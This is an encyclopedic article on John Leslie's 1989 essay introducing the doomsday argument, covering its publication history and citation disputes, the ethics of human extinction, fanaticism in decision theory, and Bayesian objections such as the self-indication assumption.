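# John Leslie's 1989 essay "Risking the World's End"

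## The essay, its publication and the book that followed

"Risking the World's End" is an essay by the philosopher John Leslie, which the Canadian Nuclear Society printed in its Bulletin in May 1989. It was an early, perhaps the first, printed statement of the doomsday argument. According to this argument, a person's place in the order of all human births, past and future, is a reason to think human extinction is likelier to come soon than the evidence about wars, diseases and accidents alone would suggest. A version of the essay appeared in the journal Interchange in 1990, and in 1996 Leslie published a book on the same subject, *The End of the World: The Science and Ethics of Human Extinction*.

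Leslie, born in 1940 and educated at Oxford, was a professor of philosophy at the University of Guelph in Ontario. In *Value and Existence* (1979) he argued that there may be a universe because it is ethically required, an idea that goes back to Plato. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's career sketch, that work drew him towards the "fine-tuning" of the cosmos, the puzzle of why its physical parameters allow intelligent life to evolve, and he became known in the philosophy of cosmology for his articles on it and his book *Universes* (1989).

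Leslie came to the subject of human extinction through cosmology. In the early 1970s the cosmologist Brandon Carter had stated the anthropic principle, according to which observers can find themselves only in places, times and universes where observers can exist. The doomsday argument applies the same kind of thinking to a person's position in human history. In *The end is nigh*, an article for the Times Higher Education, Leslie (1996) called it a natural application of Carter's principle. He kept this work separate from his metaphysics, writing in a paper on anthropic reasoning that the idea of a creative ethical principle behind the universe had nothing to do with the anthropic principle as he and Carter understood it.

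### The Bulletin and the citation

The Canadian Nuclear Society began in 1979 as a branch of the Canadian Nuclear Association and became independent only in 1998. In the society's *CNS Bulletin* (2015), its publisher called it the principal society for professional workers in Canada's nuclear industry and said that one of its main purposes was to spread expert technical knowledge. The Bulletin accordingly carried technical work, such as a 1986 paper on how Ontario Hydro, the province's electricity company, decided which of its older reactors needed design changes, and a 1995 survey of the technical and economic record of nuclear development in Canada. Leslie's first readers were therefore mostly engineers and scientists, and probably few of them followed the philosophical journals in which he later defended the argument.

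Everything here about the essay comes from later writers who cited it, not from the essay itself. They show when and where it was published, how long it was, and that it set out the doomsday argument, but they don't record how Leslie organized his case, which dangers he named in 1989, or what odds he gave.

Two later papers disagree on the essay's volume number. Kopf, Krtouš and Page (1994), in *Too Soon for Doom Gloom?*, a critique of the doomsday argument by three physicists at the University of Alberta, cite it as volume 10, number 3, pages 10 to 15. Ćirković (2002), in *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology*, an annotated bibliography on the far future of the universe, gives the same pages and the month of May, but volume 21. Neither reference list is reliable enough to settle the question, since Kopf and colleagues enter one of Leslie's 1990 papers twice and Ćirković reverses the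 subtitle of Leslie's 1996 book.

The Bulletin's own numbering puts the 1989 essay in volume 10. The archive kept by the Canadian Nuclear Society starts with 1980. The Ontario Hydro paper came out in volume 7 in 1986, according to nuceng.ca's *Safety Documents*, and another list on nuceng.ca places the 1995 survey in volume 16. The 2015 issue belongs to volume 36. In each case, the volume number is the year minus 1979. The figure 21 is the volume number of *Interchange*, and Ćirković, or somebody he copied from, probably mixed up the two references. The correct citation is therefore *Bulletin of the Canadian Nuclear Society* 10(3), May 1989, pages 10 to 15.

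The Interchange version is on pages 49 to 58 of volume 21, number 1. Interchange is a quarterly review of education, so its audience was as far from academic philosophy as the Bulletin's. Kopf and colleagues list both printings under a single number in their references, which is the main reason to treat the second as a version of the first. The Interchange version is ten pages long, while the Bulletin version is six. Leslie may have added material, or Interchange may have had smaller pages.

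### How the doomsday argument reached print

Leslie credited the argument to Carter, but accounts of when Carter thought of it differ by a few years. In February 1996 Leslie put the discovery "a dozen years ago", or about 1984. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote at the opening of *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument* (1996) that Carter had conceived it some fifteen years before, or about 1981. Ćirković dates it to the early 1980s. Kopf and colleagues trace it to Carter's lectures, which they describe as largely unpublished and for which they cite a 1983 paper. If the lectures behind that paper contained the argument, Leslie's date is slightly too late.

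None of these writers explains why Carter held back. Leslie remarked only that Carter "kept fairly quiet" about it. Carter did express a reservation about the name in June 1994, when he told the Alberta physicists that he disliked describing the end of human history as "doom". Leslie told them that same month that the name had come from the physicist Frank Tipler, co-author with John Barrow of *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle* (1986).

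Tipler also passed rumours of Carter's discovery on to Leslie, according to Bostrom's *The Doomsday Argument* (2002), a chapter of his book *Anthropic Bias*. The rumours may not have included all of Carter's reasoning, and it is unclear how much of it Leslie had to work out for himself before he wrote the essay.

Ćirković calls the essay "the very first exposition of the Doomsday Argument in print". Two other publications of 1989 bear on that claim. The first is Leslie's own *Universes*. Kopf and colleagues cite page 214 of it among the places where he argued that our position in history raises the probability of an early end. They give no month for the book, so it could have reached readers before the essay did in May. Bostrom credits Leslie with being the first to state the argument clearly in print, but his reference, "Leslie 1989", fits both works. Leslie keeps the credit whichever of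 the two came first, but the order determines whether the argument first reached engineers reading a trade bulletin or readers of a book on cosmology.

The other rival is a paper by the Danish physicist Holger Bech Nielsen, published in *Acta Physica Polonica B* in 1989 (pages 427 to 468). Kopf and colleagues treat Nielsen as an independent discoverer. So does the physicist Ken Olum, who in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* (2000) credits Carter and Leslie with introducing the argument and says that Nielsen and the astrophysicist Richard Gott each reached it separately. Bostrom is less sure about Nielsen and says Tipler might have influenced him. He also cites a Nielsen work of 1981 rather than 1989. If that date is correct and the work contains the argument, some form of the argument was in print eight years before Leslie's essay. Ćirković leaves Nielsen out and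 names only Leslie in 1989 and Gott in 1993 as the argument's first expositors.

Ćirković's "very first" is therefore stronger than the evidence supports. It is safer to say that the essay was Leslie's first article to set out the argument, and that Leslie was the first person to set it out clearly. Ćirković also grades the works in his bibliography by difficulty. He classes the essay as elementary, one step below Leslie's 1990 paper for philosophers, which suits a piece written for readers who had no reason to know the anthropic principle.

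### From the essay to the 1996 book

Leslie spent the next five years putting the argument before specialists. In 1990 he published "Is the End of the World Nigh?" in *The Philosophical Quarterly*, and that November he read a paper called "Time and the Anthropic Principle" to the Soviet Academy of Sciences in Leningrad. He published a twenty-page article with the same title in *Mind* in 1992. By then he was collecting objections and answering them one by one. The Alberta physicists formulated what they thought was their own reply to the argument, then found that Leslie had already discussed it in the *Mind* article. They had debated the subject with him at length and thanked him for it, but neither side convinced the other.

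In 1992 the philosopher of physics Dennis Dieks attacked the argument in "Doomsday – Or: The Dangers of Statistics", published in *The Philosophical Quarterly*, and a piece by Leslie begins on the page after Dieks's ends. Leslie also published "The Doomsday Argument" in *The Mathematical Intelligencer* that year. Leslie's second article in *Mind*, a short one, followed in 1993, and "Testing the Doomsday Argument" appeared in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy* in 1994. In 2002 Bostrom described Leslie as the most prolific writer on the topic, with over a dozen academic papers and a monograph.

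Leslie's book *The End of the World* seems to have begun under the essay's title. Kopf and colleagues list "Risking the World's End, work in progress" last among his works in their references. They put the titles of his forthcoming articles in quotation marks but not this one or that of his book *Universes*, which suggests that the work in progress was also a book. They were corresponding with Leslie that summer, so he is the most likely source of the entry. Routledge published *The End of the World* less than two years later, in March 1996. No source says outright that the work in progress became this book, but nothing else Leslie published in those years fits the entry as well.

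The book combines a survey of dangers with an argument about probability. Its publisher billed the first part as the earliest comprehensive survey of its kind, running from deadly diseases to experiments in high-energy physics. Leslie gave a fuller list in his newspaper article, published a month before the book: nuclear and biological war, the loss of the ozone layer, runaway greenhouse warming, new epidemics, asteroids and supernovae, genetically engineered organisms, self-copying nanotechnology, and accidents in particle accelerators. He also named computers as a threat, because they helped to control nuclear weapons, vital information systems might fail, and some artificial intelligence researchers thought it might be good if computers replaced humanity altogether.

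The survey is there partly to supply a starting figure, because the doomsday argument only adjusts the probability of extinction a person already holds, and that probability has to come from examining the dangers themselves. Leslie's own starting figure for extinction within five centuries was about 5 per cent, which he called a "guesstimate", and the argument moved him to 40 per cent. Leslie's treatment makes this dependence on the starting figure explicit, which Bostrom counts as an advantage over Gott's. Ćirković considered the book the most comprehensive discussion of the argument available in 2002.

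The book also covers ethics, as its subtitle indicates. Bostrom notes Leslie's attention to the duty to reduce the risk of extinction, and lists measures that might follow from it: nuclear disarmament, a warning system for meteors on course for Earth, care with particle experiments, and plans for dealing with weapons built by nanotechnology. Two reviews of the book, Quill and Quire's *The End of the World* and Times Higher Education's *Apocalypse sooner or later*, place it in the long history of predictions of doom. Unlike the prophets with whom his reviewers compared him, Leslie wanted readers to think the danger larger so that they would act to reduce it.

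The doomsday argument is the only element that the essay and the book are known to share. The essay may also have outlined the survey and the ethics, as the title "Risking the World's End" might suggest, though six pages would have left little room for either. Some of the book's material is almost certainly newer. Olum cites the book for Leslie's criticism of the self-indication assumption, the view that one's own existence favours hypotheses on which more observers exist. Olum accepts this assumption, which Ćirković says was first suggested in Dieks's 1992 article. The book also contains a thought experiment that Bostrom used in 1996 and called the amnesia chamber. In it, a person who does not know their birth rank, their place in the order of human births, then learns it.

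According to Olum, the book also claims that the argument depends on the absence of "radical indeterminism". If the length of human history still depends on chance, a person's birth rank is a weaker guide to it. Leslie returned to this point in *Risking human extinction* (1999), whose title is close to that of the 1989 essay. He allowed that the world is probably indeterministic but maintained that the argument, even in a weakened form, should still lead people to revise their estimates of the threats.

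## Why a small chance of extinction can carry great weight

Leslie wanted people to raise their estimates of the threats to humanity, but how much they should give up to prevent extinction depends on how bad it would be as well as how likely it is. The standard way to combine the two is to multiply the size of a loss by its probability, which gives the expected loss. For example, a one-in-ten chance of an accident that would kill 10,000 people is an expected loss of 1,000 lives. By this measure, a very unlikely disaster can outweigh a likely one if it is large enough. Extinction is the extreme case because it would kill everyone alive and prevent all future human lives.

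The figures in this example are illustrative, not Leslie's. With 5.2 billion people alive, roughly the world population in 1989, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction means an expected loss of 5,200 lives, about five times that of the industrial accident. If survival would bring another 10 trillion lives, which would take 100,000 years at ten billion a century, counting them adds 10 million to the expected loss.

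Almost all of the total therefore comes from people who may never exist, and counting them can reverse a decision. An even chance of a war that would kill a million people is an expected loss of 500,000 lives. That is nearly a hundred times the 5,200 expected from the extinction risk when only living people count, but a twentieth of the 10 million expected when possible people count too. Even if each possible person counts one two-thousandth as much as a living person, including them nearly doubles the 5,200.

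### Parfit's comparison

The Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit made a similar point without probabilities in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he believed most people think the opposite. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, while civilization is a few thousand years old, so killing the last 1 per cent could prevent nearly all of civilized history.

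In the illustration, the 99 per cent war kills about 5.15 billion people and leaves 52 million. If those survivors would have rebuilt, and 10 trillion people would have followed them, killing the survivors too would mean the loss of more than 1,900 times as many lives as the war had already taken. The difference in lives lost between the two wars would be much smaller if the survivors were likely to die out anyway.

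Parfit expected two otherwise very different groups to support his ranking. Classical utilitarians, who want the greatest sum of happiness, would object to the happiness lost. The second group sees little value in a mere sum of happiness and cares about the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world, whose highest achievements probably lie in future centuries. This second group's reason for fearing extinction does not grow in proportion to the number of future lives, so they can accept Parfit's ranking without accepting the 10 million.

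### Whether possible people count

Leslie had already defended the value of continued life in *Why Not Let Life Become Extinct?* (1983), where he argued that Earth would be "sadly underpopulated" if all life on it had died. He was responding to people who held that an empty Earth could not be sad, because nobody would be there to be sad about it, and to others who held that it would be an improvement, since living can be nasty. In a note he criticized average utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by average happiness. That theory gives no reason to prefer a population twice as large and equally happy, and Leslie considered this a fatal defect.

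Leslie devoted a chapter of the 1996 book, "Why Prolong Human History?", to the subject. In his newspaper article of that year, he complained that many philosophers think ethics serves only to limit clashes among whatever people happen to exist. On their view, if the loss of the ozone layer, for example, prevented future generations from existing, it would violate no right of theirs to be born. He called this bad philosophy and, half joking, a further threat to survival, "assuming that anyone listened to philosophers". Leslie does not argue the point in the article. He did doubt that computers could take humanity's place, because they might never be conscious and so might never have lives worth living, which suggests that he wanted to preserve conscious lives of that kind.

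Leslie held to this position in *The risk that humans will soon be extinct* (2010). He concluded that humanity's chances of colonizing the galaxy cannot be high, but that people should work to make them as high as possible and resist philosophers who see no tragedy in extinction. The low chance of colonization makes this advice harder to support by multiplying the probability of extinction by the number of lives lost. If humanity is unlikely to fill the galaxy even after avoiding the present dangers, the expected number of future lives is smaller, and so is the expected loss.

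Glannon (2021), in *A world without us*, takes the opposing view that merely possible people have no interests or rights, because they do not and will not exist, and so a world without humans would be good or bad for no one. Glannon grants that people who will actually live in the future have the same interest in avoiding suffering as people alive now. Torbjörn Tännsjö (2021), in *Who Cares?*, calls the general approach "actualism" and explains that an actualist who declines to create a happy person makes no moral mistake, while one who creates a miserable person does, because that person exists and can complain. Actualism permits humanity to end but does not require it. It also weakens the claim that extinction would be terrible for the last generation, since there will be a last generation whatever anyone does.

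For an actualist, the expected loss in the illustration stays at 5,200. A pessimist would count the 10 trillion missing lives as a benefit. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, describes a form of antinatalism according to which extinction is better even if the additional people would have been happy and harmed nobody. According to the Times Higher Education review, the "risks from philosophy" in Leslie's 1996 book include Schopenhauer's pessimism, as well as negative utilitarianism, the doctrine that reducing suffering matters and adding happiness does not.

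Parfit described a problem for the view that an act can be bad only if it is bad for somebody. Large policies affect who meets whom and when they have children. If a risky policy causes a catastrophe centuries later, its victims would probably never have existed under a safer one, so as long as their lives were worth living, the policy was not worse for them. Most people still think the policy is wrong. Parfit could not find a principle that explained why, and he wrote that until someone did, philosophers should conceal the problem from those deciding whether to expand nuclear energy.

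Philosophers also dispute whether possible people lack claims. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns and Johann Frick hold that nonexistence cannot harm anyone, and that preventing good lives is therefore not part of what makes causing extinction wrong. Beard and Kaczmarek (2020) reply to them in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*. Even if Finneron-Burns and Frick are right, their view removes one objection to extinction and leaves others in place.

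Leslie's position can also be defended without a right to be born. A world full of good lives can be better than an empty one even if nobody has wronged the unborn. Leslie suggests this in the 1983 paper when he asks whether the absence of life would be sad, since the answer need not depend on whether anyone has a complaint. But an actualist can reject this claim too, and no calculation will settle whether that is a mistake.

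### Tännsjö and the repugnant conclusion

Counting possible lives raises the problem of the repugnant conclusion, Parfit's name for an implication of adding up welfare. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion*, the implication is that for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be better even though its members' lives are barely worth living. In *Doom soon?*, a critical notice of Leslie's 1996 book, Tännsjö (1997) sympathized with the book's main thrust but found the doomsday argument unconvincing and the treatment of value incomplete, because Leslie had not dealt with this problem.

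Ten billion people with a welfare of 100 each have a total welfare of 1 trillion, while two trillion people with a welfare of 1 each have a total of 2 trillion. A theory that ranks outcomes by total welfare must therefore rank the second higher. The same reasoning produces the 10 million in the illustration, which counts future lives regardless of how good they would be. A long future of lives barely worth living could then outrank a short future of excellent ones.

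The complaint seems fair, given what Leslie had already written. Ranking outcomes by average happiness would avoid the repugnant conclusion, but he had rejected that method in 1983. Another way to avoid it is to give each additional person less value as the population grows, so that the total value never exceeds a limit. Parfit objected that a similar limit on the badness of suffering is implausible, so the theory treats good and bad lives inconsistently.

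Tännsjö accepts the repugnant conclusion. He has argued that the lives in the larger population would be much like those of privileged people today, and his 2021 paper maintains that recognizing why extinction matters requires some "total" view that implies the conclusion. That claim is too strong, because there are other reasons for preventing extinction. Mogensen lists several in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, including the view that humanity is itself a valuable thing that people should conserve. In *On becoming extinct*, Lenman (2002) holds that it doesn't matter, impersonally, when humanity disappears, but he thinks people reasonably want successors who will remember them and their work. Such reasons avoid the repugnant conclusion, but they don't support multiplying a tiny probability by trillions of lives.

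### Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

Even someone who counts every possible life may doubt that we should multiply the number of lives at stake by a small probability. The future could hold far more than 10 trillion lives. *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* (Tarsney 2026) quotes Bostrom's 2013 estimate that lowering the risk of existential catastrophe by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. That is 100 million lives for a reduction in risk of one in 100 million, so the estimate assumes at least 10,000 trillion lives at stake. If we multiply in this way, a large enough future can make up for any probability, however small, and speculative projects with almost no chance of success would take priority over nearly everything else.

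The underlying thesis, which philosophers call fanaticism, is that for any sure gain and any probability above zero, some finite prize is large enough to make that chance of winning it the better option. A plain-language *Summary* of a paper by Hayden Wilkinson gives the example of a donor choosing between two charities for a $2,000 gift. One will certainly prevent a death from malaria. The other will research positronium, an exotic form of matter, with a tiny chance of bringing astronomically many blissful lives into existence. If the donor multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, the research has the higher expected value.

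In Tarsney's starkest case, the reasoning that makes a small risk of extinction so serious can also require accepting almost certain extinction. Humanity can choose either a very good future for certain or a gamble with one chance in 10^100 of an even better future and annihilation otherwise. If the better future is good enough, fanaticism requires the gamble. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* argues for a decision theory that rejects fanaticism, and Barrett reports that his resistance to fanaticism grows stronger with reflection.

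There is also a formal objection, based on the St Petersburg game. A player tosses a coin until it lands tails and wins $2 if that takes one toss, $4 if it takes two, $8 if it takes three, and so on. Each possible result adds $1 to the expected winnings, so they are infinite, even though every prize is finite. Tarsney shows that fanatics must face similar gambles in what they value, and must prefer such a gamble to every prize it could yield. Suppose a fanatic is offered two tickets on the same coin. The better ticket pays more however the coin falls, but its holder may afterwards exchange the prize for a fresh gamble. Because the fresh gamble will look better than any prize, the fanatic foresees making the exchange and therefore takes the poorer ticket. This is certain to turn out worse than taking the better ticket and keeping the prize.

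Rejecting fanaticism also has difficulties. Suppose a person would always accept a 1 per cent cut in the chance of a prize in return for a prize ten times as good. Starting from a certainty, about 1,375 such exchanges reduce the chance to one in a million. If each exchange is an improvement, and "better than" carries over from step to step, the one-in-a-million chance of the final prize is better than the certainty of the first. In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, Beckstead and Thomas explain that one must therefore accept the long shot, refuse one of the small exchanges however much the prize grows, or deny that "better than" carries over.

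Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, argues that the first option is the least bad. One problem he finds with avoiding fanaticism is that the ranking of present choices can depend on remote events that those choices cannot affect, including events in ancient Egypt. This can happen if value has a ceiling, so that extra good counts for less as the world's total rises. The worth of a gamble today then depends on how well past lives went.

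Tarsney's own objection bears more directly on extinction. Real decisions usually shift an already substantial probability of disaster by a small amount, rather than offering a choice between a certainty and a long shot. A rule against fanaticism must cover those shifts to be of practical use. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argues that no such rule is consistent with three very modest principles, one of which forbids circular preferences. In a simplified case, there are a million equally likely states of the world, and a planner will always save one life for certain even if doing so adds a one-in-a-million chance of losing ten million. The planner accepts a million of these trades, each with its loss in a different state. Every state then gains a million lives and loses ten million, so ignoring each small risk has made a net loss of nine million lives certain.

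Tarsney concludes that rationality permits a range of attitudes to extreme risks and rules out only the most uncompromising forms of fanaticism and its opposite. If so, people don't have to let the figure of 10 million guide their actions, but those who do aren't necessarily irrational.

The fanaticism objection is weakest at the probabilities Leslie used. Even his starting figure of 5 per cent, applied to 5.2 billion people, gives an expected loss of 260 million lives, not counting people who would have been born later. The objection becomes serious for single dangers whose probability may be minute, such as a particle accelerator accident, and for the small difference one person can make to the total risk.

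## How birth order is used to raise the estimated risk

The doomsday argument revises risk estimates such as Leslie's 5 per cent using a person's place in the order of human births, which is unrelated to the dangers behind those estimates. Roughly 60 billion humans have been born so far, so a person alive today has a birth rank of about 60 billion. The argument treats this rank as if it had been drawn in a lottery.

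John J. Reilly (1998), in *The Long View*, retells an example of this kind from Leslie's 1996 book. A person has entered a lottery and thinks it 98 per cent likely that there are 1,000 entrants and 2 per cent likely that there are only 10. Their ticket is then among the first three drawn. The chance of this was three in ten with 10 entrants and three in a thousand with 1,000, so it was 100 times as likely in the small lottery. The person should now think it 67 per cent likely that the lottery is small.

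The 67 per cent comes from Bayes' rule, which fixes how far a piece of evidence should change the probabilities of competing hypotheses. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, the ratio of one hypothesis's probability to another's:

posterior odds = prior odds × (probability of the evidence if A is true ÷ probability of the evidence if B is true)

In the lottery, the prior odds on 10 entrants are 2 to 98. Multiplying by 100 gives 200 to 98, or 67 per cent.

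### From lottery tickets to birth ranks

Applying the rule to human history requires a probability for having a particular birth rank. Kopf and colleagues state the argument's assumption that in a history of N people, an observer is equally likely to hold any of the N positions, so each rank from 1 to N has probability 1/N. They admit that this is unrealistic if the observer has traits linked to birth order. Somebody who reads English, for instance, is unlikely to be among the first humans. Leslie's answer is to pick out the observer by traits that have no such link, and they find this plausible.

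Suppose there are only two possibilities. If extinction comes soon, 100 billion humans will have lived in all, and if it comes late, 100 trillion. A person who gives "soon" a prior probability of 5 per cent has prior odds of 1 to 19. The chance of a rank of 60 billion is one in 100 billion if extinction comes soon and one in 100 trillion if it comes late, which is a thousand times smaller. The posterior odds are therefore 1,000 to 19:

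P(soon | rank) = (0.05 × 1/10^11) ÷ (0.05 × 1/10^11 + 0.95 × 1/10^14) ≈ 0.98

As Bostrom explained in 1996, a person's birth rank is evidence because it could have ruled out one of the hypotheses. If extinction comes late, 99.9 per cent of all humans have ranks above 100 billion, and any of them who learned their rank would know that "soon" was false. If a high rank would refute "soon", a low rank must make "soon" more probable. The low probability of this exact rank does not produce the shift, since every exact rank is improbable.

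Nobody learns their birth rank after a period of ignorance, the way a lottery entrant learns the result. Bostrom thought in 1996 that this made no difference, because people who had estimated the risk without hearing of the argument had not taken their rank fully into account. He was less confident by 2002. He wrote in *The Doomsday Argument* that to convince someone who rejects the 1/N probabilities, a supporter would have to describe a situation in which that person has all their other relevant evidence but doesn't know their rank, and he could not find one that worked.

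The argument also concerns the number of births still to come, so it gives a date for extinction only when combined with a birth rate. In the example, 40 billion births remain if extinction comes soon. These would take 400 years at 100 million births a year, but 40,000 years at 1 million a year. A much smaller population could therefore survive for a very long time without making people alive today unusually early in the order of human births.

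The argument's effect also depends on how a person spreads the prior probability over possible totals, N. Kopf and colleagues tested priors that vary as a power of N, up to a very large maximum. If the probability falls steeply as N grows, people should expect an early end even without the argument. If larger totals are more probable, the expected total stays close to the maximum with or without the argument. The argument turns an expected long future into a short one only for priors between these two cases, where the probability falls faster than 1/N but more slowly than 1/N².

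### Leslie's estimates and the unsettled future

Leslie raised his own estimate from 5 to 40 per cent, a much smaller shift than the one in the worked example. It multiplies the odds by about 13, from 1:19 to 2:3. Yet in the newspaper article that gives these figures, Leslie also noted that roughly one in ten of all humans so far are alive now, and that the proportion might fall to one in 10,000 if humanity lasted many more centuries. Multiplying the odds by the ratio of those proportions, 1,000, would have raised his estimate to 98 per cent.

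Leslie's book was slightly more hopeful. According to the Times Higher Education review, it put the chance of surviving the next five centuries at "perhaps as high as 70 per cent", which leaves a 30 per cent risk. The reviewer, the engineer Ronald Bracewell, complained that Leslie had reported what he felt inclined to say instead of combining the separate risks by standard actuarial methods. The same complaint applies to the article, which doesn't show how to calculate the rise from 5 to 40 per cent.

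Leslie's caution probably came in large part from his doubts about whether the future is already determined. The number on a ball drawn from an urn is evidence of how many balls the urn holds only if that total was fixed before the draw. Suppose the urn holds ten balls, numbered 1 to 10, and somebody will toss a coin after the draw to decide whether to add another 990. The draw will produce a number from 1 to 10 however the coin lands, so it is no evidence about the toss. Similarly, if human survival depends on events that are not yet determined, a birth rank of 60 billion is no evidence about how they will turn out.

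Even so, Leslie (1997), in *Observer-relative chances and the doomsday argument*, thought the argument could give people reason to doubt that a long future "is as good as determined". That seems right, because anyone who believes this is claiming that the extra balls are already in the urn. He was more doubtful in *Infinitely Long Afterlives and the Doomsday Argument* (2008), writing that the argument may not lead to a strongly pessimistic conclusion in a non-deterministic world. Bostrom does not accept that indeterminism seriously weakens the argument.

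### Does existing at all favour a larger population?

The calculation so far treats a person's existence as given and uses only their position in the birth order as evidence. The main objection relies on the self-indication assumption, under which a person's existence is itself evidence for a larger population.

Kopf and colleagues start with the probability that human history contains N people, whether or not a given observer is among them. They then assume that the observer is equally likely to be any of the people in two equally probable histories. A history with a thousand times as many people is then a thousand times as likely to include the observer, so the observer's existence multiplies the probability of each history by N. Learning the observer's birth rank multiplies it by 1/N. They show that the two factors cancel, so the rank only rules out totals smaller than itself.

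In the worked example, the odds of early extinction begin at 1 to 19. Taking one's own existence into account lowers them to 1 to 19,000, because the longer history contains a thousand times as many people. Learning one's birth rank then raises them by a factor of 1,000, back to 1 to 19, so the probability is still 5 per cent.

Kopf and colleagues compare this to choosing a house at random from two roads, one with many more houses than the other. The house is probably on the longer road. But if it is the seventh from the north end, the two roads are equally likely, because each has exactly one seventh house. They claim that the doomsday argument is unnecessary for people who begin with the probabilities of the histories themselves. They do not claim to have proved it wrong, since anyone who has already given longer histories the extra factor of N still needs it to reach the right answer.

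Leslie had considered this objection in 1992 and rejected it. In an ordinary lottery, people exist whether or not they get tickets, so getting one can suggest that there were many available, but before birth there was nobody waiting for a place. Leslie thought it wrong to treat people as if they had once been "immaterial souls harbouring hopes of becoming embodied", whose chances improved if there were to be more bodies. He started from the fact that a person had been born and asked only when.

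Mark Greenberg, reviewing the 1996 book in the London Review of Books, argued that this reply undermines the doomsday argument. If a person could have had any birth rank in the long history, they would probably not have existed in the short one, which includes only a few of the same people. If instead they were certain to be among the first 100 billion, their low rank is unsurprising in either history. In a public exchange with Greenberg, Leslie answered that only the actual course of history matters, and that a vast future population would make people now alive exceptionally early even if they could not have been born later. Greenberg objected that this assumes what Leslie needs to show, that a large future population is unlikely.

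Greenberg's dilemma is less damaging if the talk of random selection is only a way of assigning probabilities. Bostrom and Ćirković read it this way in *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*, writing that reasoning "as if" one were a random sample implies no physical process that distributes people among times. But a supporter who accepts this reading has to justify the 1/N probabilities without relying on the lottery.

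### Olum's defence and the presumptuous philosopher

Olum compares the two positions using an imagined coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in numbered rooms, and if it lands tails, a thousand. By Leslie and Bostrom's reasoning, a person should think heads 50 per cent likely before seeing their room number, and 99 per cent likely after finding that they are in one of the first ten rooms. On Olum's view, the person should begin by thinking tails 99 per cent likely, because a thousand possible people would be right to think so and only ten would be wrong. Finding that they are in one of the first ten rooms then lowers the probability of tails to 50 per cent.

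To decide between these answers, Olum replaces God with an experimenter who draws subjects from a large pool. If the experimenter picks everybody at random, being chosen is itself evidence of tails. Leslie's answer would be correct if the experimenter had guaranteed one particular subject a room however the coin fell. But at most ten people could have that guarantee, so after tails the other 990 could not reason this way. Everyone God creates is in the same position, so Olum concludes that the random draw is the better model.

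Olum adds that Leslie's method makes the probability of heads jump oddly. Suppose tails produces ten billion people and heads produces fewer. On Leslie's method, people who haven't yet seen their room number should give heads a probability of one half if it produces one person, but zero if it produces nobody. On the self-indication assumption, the probability falls smoothly towards zero as the number of people heads produces falls to zero.

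Olum discusses Leslie's counterexample to the self-indication assumption. One theory of the galaxy allows planets only around stars at a special distance from its centre, and the Sun is near that distance. Leslie held that this success should strongly support the theory. But under the self-indication assumption, any rival theory that puts planets everywhere starts out more probable because it allows more observers, and the Sun's position only offsets that advantage. Olum accepts this result but admits that it is quite counterintuitive.

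Bostrom's thought experiment of the "presumptuous philosopher" makes this difficulty worse. Physicists have two equally good theories of the universe, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers. Before they can run a decisive experiment, a philosopher tells them not to bother, because the theory with more observers is already a trillion times as likely. Olum agrees with the philosopher if the theories are about equally likely to begin with. But he suggests that a theory may be less probable the larger the universe it describes, much as people trust a stranger's promise of money less as the sum grows.

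Olum's suggestion doesn't help with Bostrom and Ćirković's second version, in which the universe is the same size under both theories but has a trillion times the density of observers under one of them. The philosopher bets $10,000 against the physicists' $1,000 on the more populous theory and loses. Although the experiment has only a one-in-a-million chance of error, the philosopher still thinks the less populous theory has only a one-in-a-million chance of being true, and accepts the same bet on a repeat of the experiment.

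This is a strong objection to the self-indication assumption, but it does not make the doomsday argument sound. Bostrom and Ćirković reject both. They hold that when a person reasons as a random member of a group of observers, the choice of group can depend on what that person knows at the time. The 1/N probabilities are then optional, and Bostrom and Ćirković think their strange consequences are a reason to reject them. Olum describes one such consequence, taken from Bostrom. If people firmly resolved to colonize space only after a nearby star exploded, the argument would imply that the explosion was less likely, because colonization would place them among the earliest members of a vast population.

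### Who counts

That group of observers is the reference class. The choice of class affects the result, though Leslie thought in 1996 that it mattered little. People could include heavily modified descendants or leave them out, depending on whose future interested them. Leslie argued that even a very narrow class, such as everyone born in or after the week of one's own birth, would not justify predicting an immediate end, because the prior probability of an end in that particular week is tiny.

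*The Doomsday Argument* shows why this is not enough. Suppose the people who know that Crick and Watson discovered the structure of DNA will die out exactly when humanity does, and someone gives that extinction a 25 per cent chance of happening before 2100. Counting only those people gives a different posterior probability from counting all humans, although the event and the prior are the same. Simpson (2016), in *Apocalypse Now?*, considers the problem harmless as long as nobody picks a class because it began recently, such as people born since the invention of nuclear weapons. This excludes the worst cases but doesn't settle whether intelligent machines would count as human. The self-indication assumption has an advantage here because the factors of N and 1/N cancel whichever class a person uses.

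### An unresolved dispute

Simpson also claims to have revived the doomsday argument in a form that escapes the cancellation. Simpson asks how observers are divided among civilizations rather than how many there are in total. For any given total, many modest civilizations contain more people with a birth rank of 60 billion than a few gigantic ones do, so having that rank is evidence for modest civilizations. Increasing the total does not change this comparison, so the self-indication assumption does not cancel the evidence.

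Simpson puts the risk of a global catastrophe at 0.2 per cent a year for the coming century, or about 18 per cent in total. But this figure depends heavily on a prior that gives equal weight to every tenfold range of a civilization's minimum population. Olum had already criticized a prior of this form when Gott applied it to how long things last. We have no other civilizations to observe, so there is little evidence to correct a bad choice of prior.

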